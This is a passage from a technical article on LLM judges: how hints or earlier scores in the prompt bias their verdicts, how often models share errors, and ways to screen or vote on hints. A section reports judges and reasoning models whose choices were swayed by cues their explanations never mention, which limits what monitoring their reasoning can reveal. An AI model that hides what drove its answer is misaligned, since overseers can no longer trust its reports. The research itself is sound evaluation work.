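| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.00) | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.00) | +0.1 |
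| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, two of them only slightly. The two largest shifts came from strong commercial models, so choosing a more capable judge does not protect against this. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error.

In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 was apparently stricter because the history showed that the text had already failed, not because it was simply copying the earlier score. Its mean score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with the revision notice and 4.36 with an earlier score. Its new score almost always began with 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, each additional point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

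Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference between the second and third conditions to the score, because the third prompt also gave the attempt number. A judge may also reasonably give some weight to a score it has been told is genuine. Still, the experiment shows that a judge's second score is not independent if the first one is in the prompt.

A second experiment used wrong labels instead of scores, which is closer to showing a judge another model's verdict. GPT-4.1 classified 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had assigned each item to one of three classes, and an older model, Llama-3-8B, had misclassified 222 of them. On those 222 items, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time with no history and 23.0% with the revision notice, but only 11.3% when the prompt contained Llama's wrong label.

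These items also show that a judge can agree with a hint without copying it. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label as Llama in 65.8% of cases without seeing Llama's label, and in 81.5% after seeing it. A developer who looked only at the second figure would greatly overestimate how much the judge copied.

For the 219 items that Llama had classified correctly, the prompt included a randomly chosen wrong label. Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two changes to the instructions, one requiring step-by-step analysis and the other warning the judge to disregard any earlier results.

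| Instructions | Accuracy, no history | Accuracy, wrong label shown | Right verdicts changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 (10.2%) |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 (13.4%) |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 (4.3%) |

The warning prevented the loss of accuracy here, but it didn't stop an earlier score from lowering the judge's rating. In a test on a single summary, GPT-4.1's rating fell by 0.43 points with the standard instructions, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis. With the warning, the drop no longer depended on how high the earlier score was.

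A developer can't simply add this warning to a prompt with a useful hint, because a judge that obeyed it would ignore correct hints too. The experiment did not test a milder caution, such as "this may be wrong".

### Scored examples added on purpose

Some developers give a judge an earlier score so that it uses the scale more consistently. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on 1,753 questions from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. Each question has four answers, which the judge scores separately from 1 to 10. The judge is right only if the best answer gets the highest score, and a tie counts as an error.

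Before each answer that the judge, GPT-5.4, had to score, the prompt showed an example with a different question, an answer and its score. The example was a good answer, a bad answer, one of each, or an answer from another category of question. The table gives the judge's accuracy when it scored each answer once and when the researchers averaged eight scores.

| Example in the prompt | One score | Average of eight scores |
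|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

The bad answer helped most, but its gain of 2.1 points is about as large as the margin of error on either figure. An example from another category helped as much as a good answer from the same category, so the judge was probably learning about the scale rather than the subject. Averaging eight scores helped far more than any example, and adding examples on top of averaging made almost no difference.

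These results don't contradict those of Kapetanovic and colleagues. In their study, the earlier score was supposedly for the same text the judge was checking. In Lail and Markham's, it was for an answer to a different question, so the judge had no verdict to copy. Lail and Markham also used the same example for all four answers to a question. If the example lowered all four scores equally, accuracy, like AUROC, would not change, so their test can't rule out a general shift in the scores.

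For localization, the equivalent would be an annotated example from a different source, like those in the 2026 image competition. It would contain no verdict on "430" for the judge to copy.

### When the judge trusts its memory over the reference

Judges can also give too little weight to the text in the prompt, as many did when Lee and colleagues told them to grade answers against a false reference. Each question, drawn from four sets of factual questions, had a true reference and a false one. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence answer to match each reference, and each judge graded both answers against both references.

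On SciQ's science questions, random false references lowered accuracy by up to 59.8 points (for Llama-3.3-70B), and plausible ones by up to 22.0. The next table shows how often five of the thirteen judges followed the instructions when the false reference was random.

| Judge | Rejected the true answer, as instructed | Accepted the false answer, as instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% |
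| Qwen-3-30B | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o rejected most answers of both kinds. It seems to have rejected an answer if either the reference or its memory contradicted it. The small reasoning model accepted most answers of both kinds, as if a match with either one was enough. If the models behaved the same way when marking hallucinations, a judge like GPT-4o would raise false alarms whenever a hint conflicted with its memory, and the small reasoning model would miss errors that the hint or its memory seemed to confirm.

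Three further results suggest that the judges' own knowledge caused the failures. When the false reference was the judge's own answer to the question, accuracy was almost the same as with the true reference. The judges disregarded the names of famous people more often than those of obscure people. They also followed false references more readily on facts that change quickly, where their beliefs were probably weaker.

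Prompting only partly solved the problem. The table gives the accuracy that GPT-4o lost, in percentage points, when the reference was false.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| "Use only the reference" | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
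| Step-by-step reasoning, majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Explicitly telling the judge to use only the reference helped in every column, but most of the loss remained. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible references. With random references, it made results much worse on SciQ but not on PopQA, which consists largely of questions about people. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge openly cited its own knowledge. In one, the false reference named the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

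These judges should have followed the reference because their instructions defined a correct answer as one that matched it. A hint doesn't define the correct answer, so an instruction like "use only the reference" would make a judge worse if the "reference" were really another model's answer.

But a judge shouldn't rely on memorized facts to reject a false hint either. If it has memorized that the clinic opened in 2009, it may mark "2011" as a hallucination even though the source gives that year.

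### Whether the judge's explanation reveals copying

Asking the judge to explain its verdict can make it obvious that the judge overrode a reference, as in the Mowgli case. Explanations are much less reliable for detecting copying, because they may not reveal that something in the prompt influenced the verdict.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges that chose the better of two answers and gave a brief reason. The prompt included an invented label for each answer, such as the year it was written. GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other to 1950, but 42% when the dates were swapped. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its explanations.

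Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more labels. In the table, the shift is how much swapping the labels changed how often the judge chose the first answer. A shift near zero means the labels had little overall effect. These rows show the range of results, not the average.

| Label | Judge | Task | Shift, in points | Explanations that mention the label |
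|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | GPT-4o | factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Date | Qwen3-235B | factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Date | Claude 3 Haiku | stories | 71 | 0% |
| Author's education | Qwen3-235B | stories | 74 | 13% |
| Author's ethnicity | Qwen3-235B | factual answers | −3 | 46% |
| Author's ethnicity | Gemma-3-27B | factual answers | 0 | 25% |

Claude 3 Haiku's choices depended heavily on the dates, but its explanations never mentioned them. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, even though ethnicity hardly affected its choices. Checking whether an explanation mentions a label is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether the label influenced the verdict.

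The prompt may have made the judge less likely to mention the labels in two ways. It asked the judge to consider correctness and clarity, which gave it little reason to discuss an author or a date. It also asked for the choice before the reason, so the judge wrote its explanation after it had decided. A judge may have more reason to mention a hint about patient numbers, because that hint is relevant to the verdict and a label only describes where the answer came from.

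*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that when a cue in the prompt influences the answer, reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, mention it significantly more often than other models do. But the rate varies greatly. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave twelve open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The models were answering questions, not judging. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

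It did in 69.7% of cases overall, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Cases acknowledged |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% |
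| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The first two are most like a hint from a second model because they report someone's answer to the same question. The models acknowledged these two least.

These rates depend on the counting method. A looser method, which accepted any mention of typical keywords and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6% instead of 69.7% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. The models evidently often mentioned the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer.

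Whether a developer sees the judge acknowledge the hint depends even more on where they look. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A developer who keeps only the judge's final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

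Many researchers call a chain of thought unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it. (Here "faithful" means true to how the model reached its answer, rather than supported by a source.) Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text can't list everything that influenced a model, so the reasoning can be accurate and still leave out the hint.

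One study tested three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer were unfaithful. Replacing the reasoning in these cases with three dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so those answers had depended on at least some of the written reasoning.

They also generated 128 responses per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a chance close to 0.9 of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, the chance barely rose with more responses. If every response had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of just 13% would be enough to produce the 0.9 figure, so even that result is only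 weak reassurance.

Their third test is the most useful for judges because it separates two ways in which a hint can act. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

- direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written after the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

The professor's opinion changed the answer by changing the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. This indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions.

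The model Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. But they reached the same conclusions when they repeated two tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words. These were the first test and another that made the tested model unlearn individual reasoning steps.

Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought as worthless because it omits a hint, but the omission doesn't show that the judge checked the source. Whether the reasoning is incomplete or unfaithful, a developer can't tell from it that the judge copied the hint, so comparing verdicts with different hints is still the better test.

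The indirect effect suggests checking the judge's explanation for false statements about the source. Suppose the judge has read the hint "430 patients" and writes, "The source confirms that the clinic treated 430 patients." The judge hasn't mentioned the hint, but its statement about the source is false. A program that searches the source for "430 patients" will find nothing. If the judge writes only "The figures are accurate", the program has no specific claim to search for.

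## Choosing the model that supplies the hint

A developer who knows how often right and wrong hints change the judge's verdict can use those rates to help choose a hint model. From them, the developer can estimate how accurate the hint model has to be and how much it matters if the hint model makes the same mistakes as the judge.

### When a hint gains more than it loses

Suppose the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on each item, for instance on whether "430" is an error. Four numbers determine whether hints raise its accuracy:

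- w, the share of items where the judge is wrong without a hint and the hint is right
- v, the share of items where the judge is right without a hint and the hint is wrong
- r, the repair rate
- b, the break rate

net gain = w × r − v × b

In this example, the judge is 80% accurate, with a break rate of 0.236 and a repair rate of 0.40. Shu measured that break rate for ordinary wrong statements about images, but the repair rate is only illustrative.

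| Hint model's accuracy | Both wrong | w | v | Net gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3% (independent errors) | 17% | 12% | +4.0 |
| 85% | 10% | 10% | 5% | +2.8 |
| 70% | 6% (independent errors) | 14% | 24% | −0.1 |
| 70% | 15% | 5% | 15% | −1.5 |

The 85% model helps even when it shares many of the judge's errors, and the 70% model doesn't help even when its errors are independent. To see why, let j be the judge's error rate, h the hint model's error rate, and c the share of items that both get wrong. Then w is j − c and v is h − c, so

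net gain = r × j − b × h − (r − b) × c

Each additional point of shared errors removes a chance of a repair but also a risk of a break, so it reduces the hint's net benefit by only r − b, or 0.164 points here. Each additional point of hint errors that the judge doesn't share reduces it by b, or 0.236 points.

A hint model can be less accurate than the judge and still help. In this example, it breaks even at about 70% accuracy if its errors are independent of the judge's, and at about 75% if they overlap as much as in the rows with more shared errors.

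The result also depends on how easily a hint changes the judge's verdict. In Shu's tests, deliberately false statements overturned from 17.1% of one judge's right verdicts to 47.9% of another's. With a break rate of 0.479, the table's 4.0-point gain would shrink to 1.1 points.

### What the calculation leaves out

If the judge and the hint are both wrong, the formula counts no change, because the verdict was already wrong. But a hint that agrees with a wrong verdict may make the judge more confident in it. A system that sends only uncertain verdicts to a person would then be less likely to catch the mistake.

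A wrong hint can also be useful. If the source gives 340 as the number of patients a clinic treated and the summary gives 430, a hint of 350 is wrong, but it contradicts the summary and could lead the judge to check the source and find the correct number.

The formula's most serious omission is that it also assumes nothing changes on items where the judge and the hint are both right. It therefore predicts a gain of r × j, or 8 points in the example, for a hint model that is never wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports a case where correct text did harm. Showing the judge the source article made its complaints about news summaries more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain in precision. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped.

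*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports the same contrast for decision models, which are fast classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. A small decision model called Kev-4B reached 88.0% accuracy on JudgeBench when given a reference answer. On the precise-instruction questions of RewardBench 2, where many different answers can be acceptable, it scored 28% with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist.

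Summaries are much more like the second kind of task, so a developer should use the formula only for details where the hint and the output can contradict each other, such as the number of patients. The developer should count false alarms on omitted details separately.

### How often two models fail on the same items

The share of items that both models get wrong depends on their error rates and on the correlation ρ between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the relation, which in the notation used here is

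c = j × h + ρ × √(j(1 − j) × h(1 − h))

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0. In the table's two rows with more shared errors, ρ is about 0.49, which is high but within the range researchers have measured.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, much as a judge checks a claim against a source. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this average into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

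effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Ambiguous sentences, on which the majority label is debatable, could account for part of the overlap, but the effective number was only 2.67 even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

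For a single hint, a more useful measure is how often the hint model is wrong when the judge is wrong. Kohli's judges were wrong on about 32% of the items on average. With a correlation of 0.39, this implies that when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the same correlation would produce a gain of 3.1 points with the 85% hint model and a loss of 1.2 points with the 70% model.

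When two models both answer a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models did so 42% of the time in one large set of multiple-choice results and 60% of the time in another, at least about twice the expected rate. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so a developer who replaces a weak hint model with a strong one may get fewer wrong hints, but a larger share of them may match the judge's own errors.

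Multiple-choice tests can also make joint failures look rarer than they are. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found some science questions that every model got wrong when it had to write the answer. When the same set of questions came with answer options, there were almost none that every model got wrong. A judge marking hallucinations has no answer options to choose from, so its task is probably closer to the written format.

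### A different kind of model with the same mistakes

A developer might expect a judge and a hint model that work in different ways to make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five rated essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. For each of seven sets of ratings, the paper took the decision model's 12 most confident errors and checked whether the LLM judges had made the same ones.

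| | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|
| LLM verdicts that repeated the error | 96.0% | 86.5% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 50.3% | 47.9% |
| Repeated by the vendors' higher-priced models | 94.8% | 79.8% |

The LLM judges never saw the decision model's answers, so they can't have copied them.

These figures probably overstate how often the judges share errors in general, because they cover only the most confident errors. The human raters disagreed with one another on 62 of the 72 Jev errors that had several raters, so some of the "errors" may be defensible ratings. When all of Jev's errors are counted, the LLM judges still repeated them more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six of the seven sets and by 9 on the other. Jev's confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust its hints, because the judge is most likely to share Jev's most confident errors.

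### Models that agree about invented facts

Two models can also agree about something that neither could know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models from four families to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, such as a "Peterson interaction" between particles, and to name the correct answer. Other models then answered the questions, and their answers matched those of the model that wrote the question 54% of the time. Guessing would give 25%.

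Agreement rose to 86% when the model writing the question first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept, even though the answering models never saw that paragraph. The length of the options explains some of this, because the "correct" option was often the longest in these questions. But always choosing the longest option would have scored below 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they tried to guess the answers themselves.

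This weakens the assumption behind cross-model checking, that independent models rarely invent the same detail. If a developer asks two models who paid for the clinic and the source doesn't include the answer, both may answer "the city" because it is plausible. Their agreement would not be evidence that the claim is true or that the source supports it. The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may decline such questions more often, but it is still safer to ask the hint model to answer only from the source and to let it reply that the source doesn't include the answer.

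### What an outside model can detect

A second model is most useful for errors that the generator (the model that wrote the output being checked) makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples are all wrong in the same way. On science questions, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer other errors. A method that measures how much the samples vary had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse.

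The errors differed between models. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama may have been right, made a different mistake, or made the same mistake in only some of its samples. The 9.6% is far below Rao and Callison-Burch's 96%, partly because the definition is strict and the answers are open-ended, whereas the 96% comes from ratings with only a few possible values.

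To use this difference, Tan and colleagues gave the generator's answer to an outside model and trained a small classifier on that model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes as it processes the text. Combining this classifier with one trained on the generator's own hidden states raised AUROC on self-consistent errors in every comparison, by 0.015 to 0.100.

*External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) used hidden states to find the first token of each hallucinated span, which is closer to localization. Random guessing would score 0.005 on its metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. On text generated by Mistral-7B, the best classifier using Mistral's own states scored 0.221, while the best one using states from the smaller SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) scored 0.242. However, there were only 57 of these first tokens, and the researchers trained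 each classifier only once. Two of the five types of classifier did better with Mistral's own states.

Neither experiment put a hint in a judge's prompt. A model's hidden states may contain signs of an error that never appear in its written answer. A trained classifier can learn to read those signs, but a judge has only the text. Reading hidden states also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services generally don't provide. The results suggest that an outside model can catch errors the generator misses, but they don't show how often its written hints would help a judge.

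### Accuracy

The break-even calculation favours the hint model that is most accurate on the outputs the judge will check. A model with a high benchmark score can be a poor choice if it makes the same mistakes as the generator, because its hints will confirm the errors the judge is supposed to find.

Some direct evidence supports using a strong hint model. In Shu's experiment, only the reference sentences written by a strong outside model had a net effect clearly above zero. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o's answers to 11 weaker judges, which had to choose the better of two responses to an instruction. The table shows the judges' mean accuracy on five sets of human preferences.

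| Reference in the prompt | Instructions for using it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.7% |
| The judge's own answer | brief | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer | brief | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o's answer | detailed | 79.1% |

With the same brief instructions, an answer from the stronger model, GPT-4o, raised the score by only 0.7 points more than the judge's own answer, which is within the margin of error. Detailed instructions for using GPT-4o's answer added 5.1 points. None of these tests combined the judge's own answer with the detailed instructions, so how much of the final gain came from GPT-4o's ability is unclear. A better hint model may not help much if the prompt doesn't explain how to use the hint.

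Those detailed instructions would be unsuitable for marking hallucinations. They describe the reference as "factually correct" and tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond it, so the judge would wrongly flag accurate content that the reference leaves out.

### Model family

Models from different families usually have less correlated errors, but the difference is often small.

| Study | Task | Same family | Different families |
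|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Reasoning problems | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *SynthAVE* | Product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | True and false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 |

For comparison, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers by the same model. The gap in *SynthAVE* (2026) may be larger than the others partly because some of its 21 judges apparently differed only in their prompts. In Kohli's experiment, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

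Lower correlation doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models by training classifiers on their hidden states. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing different families no longer helped. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a model's family is a poor substitute for measuring how often the pair shares errors.

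Suppose the judge in the earlier example is 80% accurate and the hint model is 85% accurate. With *SynthAVE*'s correlations, the net gain from the hint would be 3.2 points if the two models came from different families and 2.7 if they came from the same one. A hint model from the judge's own family would need to be only about 1.5 points more accurate than one from another family to match its gain. Family would matter more at a higher repair rate. At 0.80, the difference in net gain would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.4.

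The advice to avoid models related to the generator is also an inference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 multimodal models write image captions and score one another's. After they adjusted for caption quality and judge strictness, every model favoured its own captions, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured those of related models. A hint model related to the generator may share the generator's preferences and so repeat its mistakes, but the study didn't test hints.

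### Size

Tan and colleagues compared four outside models on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, whose own hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.825. The last column combines the outside model's states with Qwen2.5-7B's own.

| Outside model | Family | Outside model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | same | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | different | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | same | 0.869 | 0.869 |
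| Llama-3.1-70B | different | 0.874 | 0.879 |

Replacing a small outside model with a large one added about 0.033 within either family, while changing the family added only about 0.010 at either size. Even the 3B models helped a little. These results come from one generator and one set of questions, but they agree with the calculation that a better model helps more than an unrelated one.

A hint model's size probably matters only because larger models tend to be more accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave a 27B model's hints to an 8B judge, the 8B judge improved far more than the 27B judge did. A developer with a strong judge can therefore expect less from any hint model, and a small one may be inaccurate enough to make the judge worse.

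### Access to the source

Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on a benchmark of claims to check against documents. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the document did far better than the strongest without it, so a hint model is no substitute for showing the judge the source.

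Most of the evidence on choosing a hint model is indirect. Ma and colleagues got their most helpful hints from a model that had read the full log, but they didn't compare it with one that had read less. A hint model probably needs the source for the same reason a judge does.

The hint model may not need the whole source. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its full-text recall. A cheaper hint model could perhaps work from such an extract while the judge keeps the whole document. But choosing the wrong text is risky. When the judge was given a plausible but wrong document of the same length, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

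### Comparing candidates before running the judge with hints

A developer can compare several hint models without running the full paired test on each. The judge first checks a set of annotated outputs without hints, and each candidate answers from the same sources. For every disputed detail, the developer records whether the judge and the candidate are right, which gives w and v. The developer can get the repair and break rates from one paired test with a single candidate.

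This shortcut assumes that the judge responds to every candidate's hints in much the same way, which may be false if one candidate writes more convincingly than another. It works best for ruling out candidates that clearly wouldn't break even. With 400 independent details, an estimate that both models are wrong on 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points, which changes the predicted gain in the example above by only half a point. Uncertainty about the repair rate matters more. If the rate were 0.20 instead of 0.40, the 85% model with 10% shared errors would gain only 0.8 points instead of 2.8.

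## Deciding whether to show the hint, screen it or combine votes instead

A developer who has chosen a second model can show its answer to the judge, show it only if it passes a check, or keep it out of the judge's prompt and combine the two models' separate marks by a vote. Voting prevents the judge from copying the second model's mistakes, but also from using anything helpful in that model's answer.

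### Taking the blind verdict first

In blind-first judging, the judge gives a verdict without the hint, the system stores it, and the judge then gives a second verdict with the hint. This takes one more call than showing the hint from the start. In the clinic example, the second verdict might mark "430" when the first did not.

If the system later rejects the hint, it can fall back on the stored blind verdict. A human reviewer who can't reread every summary may still have time to check the recorded changes, which are the phrases that the judge marked or unmarked after reading the hint. Counting changes requires no human labels, so a developer can do it in daily use. If hints have changed 8% of verdicts for months and suddenly change 20%, something about the hint model or the documents is probably different. The record doesn't show which verdict is right, though, and storing the blind verdict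 gives no protection if the system always uses the hinted one.

The two verdicts should come from separate conversations, as in the paired test, because Kapetanovic and colleagues found that an earlier score in the prompt shifts the next one. The hinted call also needs to include the source and the checked output again. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026) tested a design in which one call wrote down evidence about two answers and another call chose between them from that record alone, and judging got worse. A hinted judge that saw only the note "city funding is unsupported" and the hint "340 patients" would also have no source to check the number against.

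### Screening a hint against other models' statements

Shu uses stored blind verdicts to screen hints. The judges, as before, choose the better of two answers about an image. The check works as follows:

1. Each of the seven judges gives a blind verdict and, without seeing the two answers, a statement about the disputed detail.
2. When a statement arrives as a hint for one judge, the system finds the position that most of the other judges' statements support.
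3. If the hint agrees with that majority, the judge sees it and gives a new verdict.
4. If the hint contradicts the majority, the system discards it and keeps the judge's blind verdict.

On the larger of the two datasets, this check blocked 84.9% of the deliberately false statements. With the check, those statements lowered accuracy by 0.50 points instead of 20.3. It also wrongly rejected 4.9% of the correct statements from real panel members. The net effect of ordinary peer statements rose from +0.42 to +1.91 points, but the data are too noisy to confirm that gain.

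The check also rejected 15.1% of the correct statements that an outside model had written for the test. This figure and the 84.9% add up to 100%, as expected if the majority was right on 84.9% of the questions, because the check rejects true statements and can accept false ones whenever the majority is wrong. Panel members' correct statements probably failed less often because the members tend to be right on the same questions.

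The check is therefore only as good as the majority, and it discards the most valuable hints, those that are right where most models are wrong. Shu acknowledges that a blind spot shared by the whole panel, or false statements planted in several places at once, could defeat it. Shared blind spots are common. All nine of Kohli's judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those pairs, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

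Screening a hint against the majority also requires the other models to have taken a position on what it claims. If a hint says that most of the clinic's patients were elderly and the other models' statements don't mention age, there is no majority on that point, so the developer has to decide in advance what to do with such a hint. When the judge has a source, a program can screen the hint without any model calls by searching the source for the hint's quotations and numbers.

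### Combining separate marks

SHROOM-Visions 2026, the competition on text about images, provides the best evidence on combining separate verdicts in localization. Its 27 teams worked in up to four languages, and according to Vázquez and colleagues, the best systems averaged a correlation of 0.58 and an IoU of 0.51. The rankings are unstable. When the organisers resampled the test set, the leading English system could place anywhere from first to tenth, so comparisons within one team's system are more informative than comparisons between teams.

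The Vroom-Vroom committee, which came first in French, Italian and Chinese, consisted of five judges. Ehsan and colleagues fine-tuned four of them on different samples of the training data and gave the fifth only examples in its prompt. Each judge marked spans without seeing the others' marks and gave each span one of three confidence levels. A program counted how many judges had marked each character and kept the characters with enough votes. A character's probability was the sum of the confidences from the judges that had marked it, divided by five, so a character marked by only one judge always received a low probability.

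The table shows averages over the four languages. The labelled data are a held-out part of the training set, and the challenge set is the competition's hidden test.

| Votes needed | Correlation, labelled data | IoU, labelled data | Correlation, challenge set | IoU, challenge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.474 | 0.426 | | |
| 1 of 5 | 0.468 | 0.411 | | |
| 2 of 5 | 0.505 | 0.449 | 0.573 | 0.494 |
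| 3 of 5 | 0.487 | 0.428 | 0.537 | 0.457 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.451 | 0.396 | | |

Requiring two votes beat the best single judge by 0.031 in correlation, while accepting every judge's marks did slightly worse than that judge alone. Requiring two votes also beat requiring a simple majority of three votes in every language. This fits the competition's definition of a hallucination, since for IoU a mark from a single annotator is enough, and 80% to 86% of the hallucinated characters were marked by only one of the three annotators. A benchmark that requires a majority of annotators, as the 2025 competition did, would probably favour a stricter threshold.

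The number of votes also tracked how many annotators agreed.

| Judges that marked the character | Annotators who marked it, on average | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 633,649 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 86,999 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 19,838 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 9,171 |
| 4 | 1.54 | 5,968 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5,260 |

A developer can therefore use the vote count as a rough confidence value. However, multiplying the last two columns shows that about 45% of all the annotators' marks were on characters that no judge had marked. Many of these marks may reflect one annotator's taste, but no voting threshold can recover any real errors among them.

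### Why an ensemble can gain on one dataset and not another

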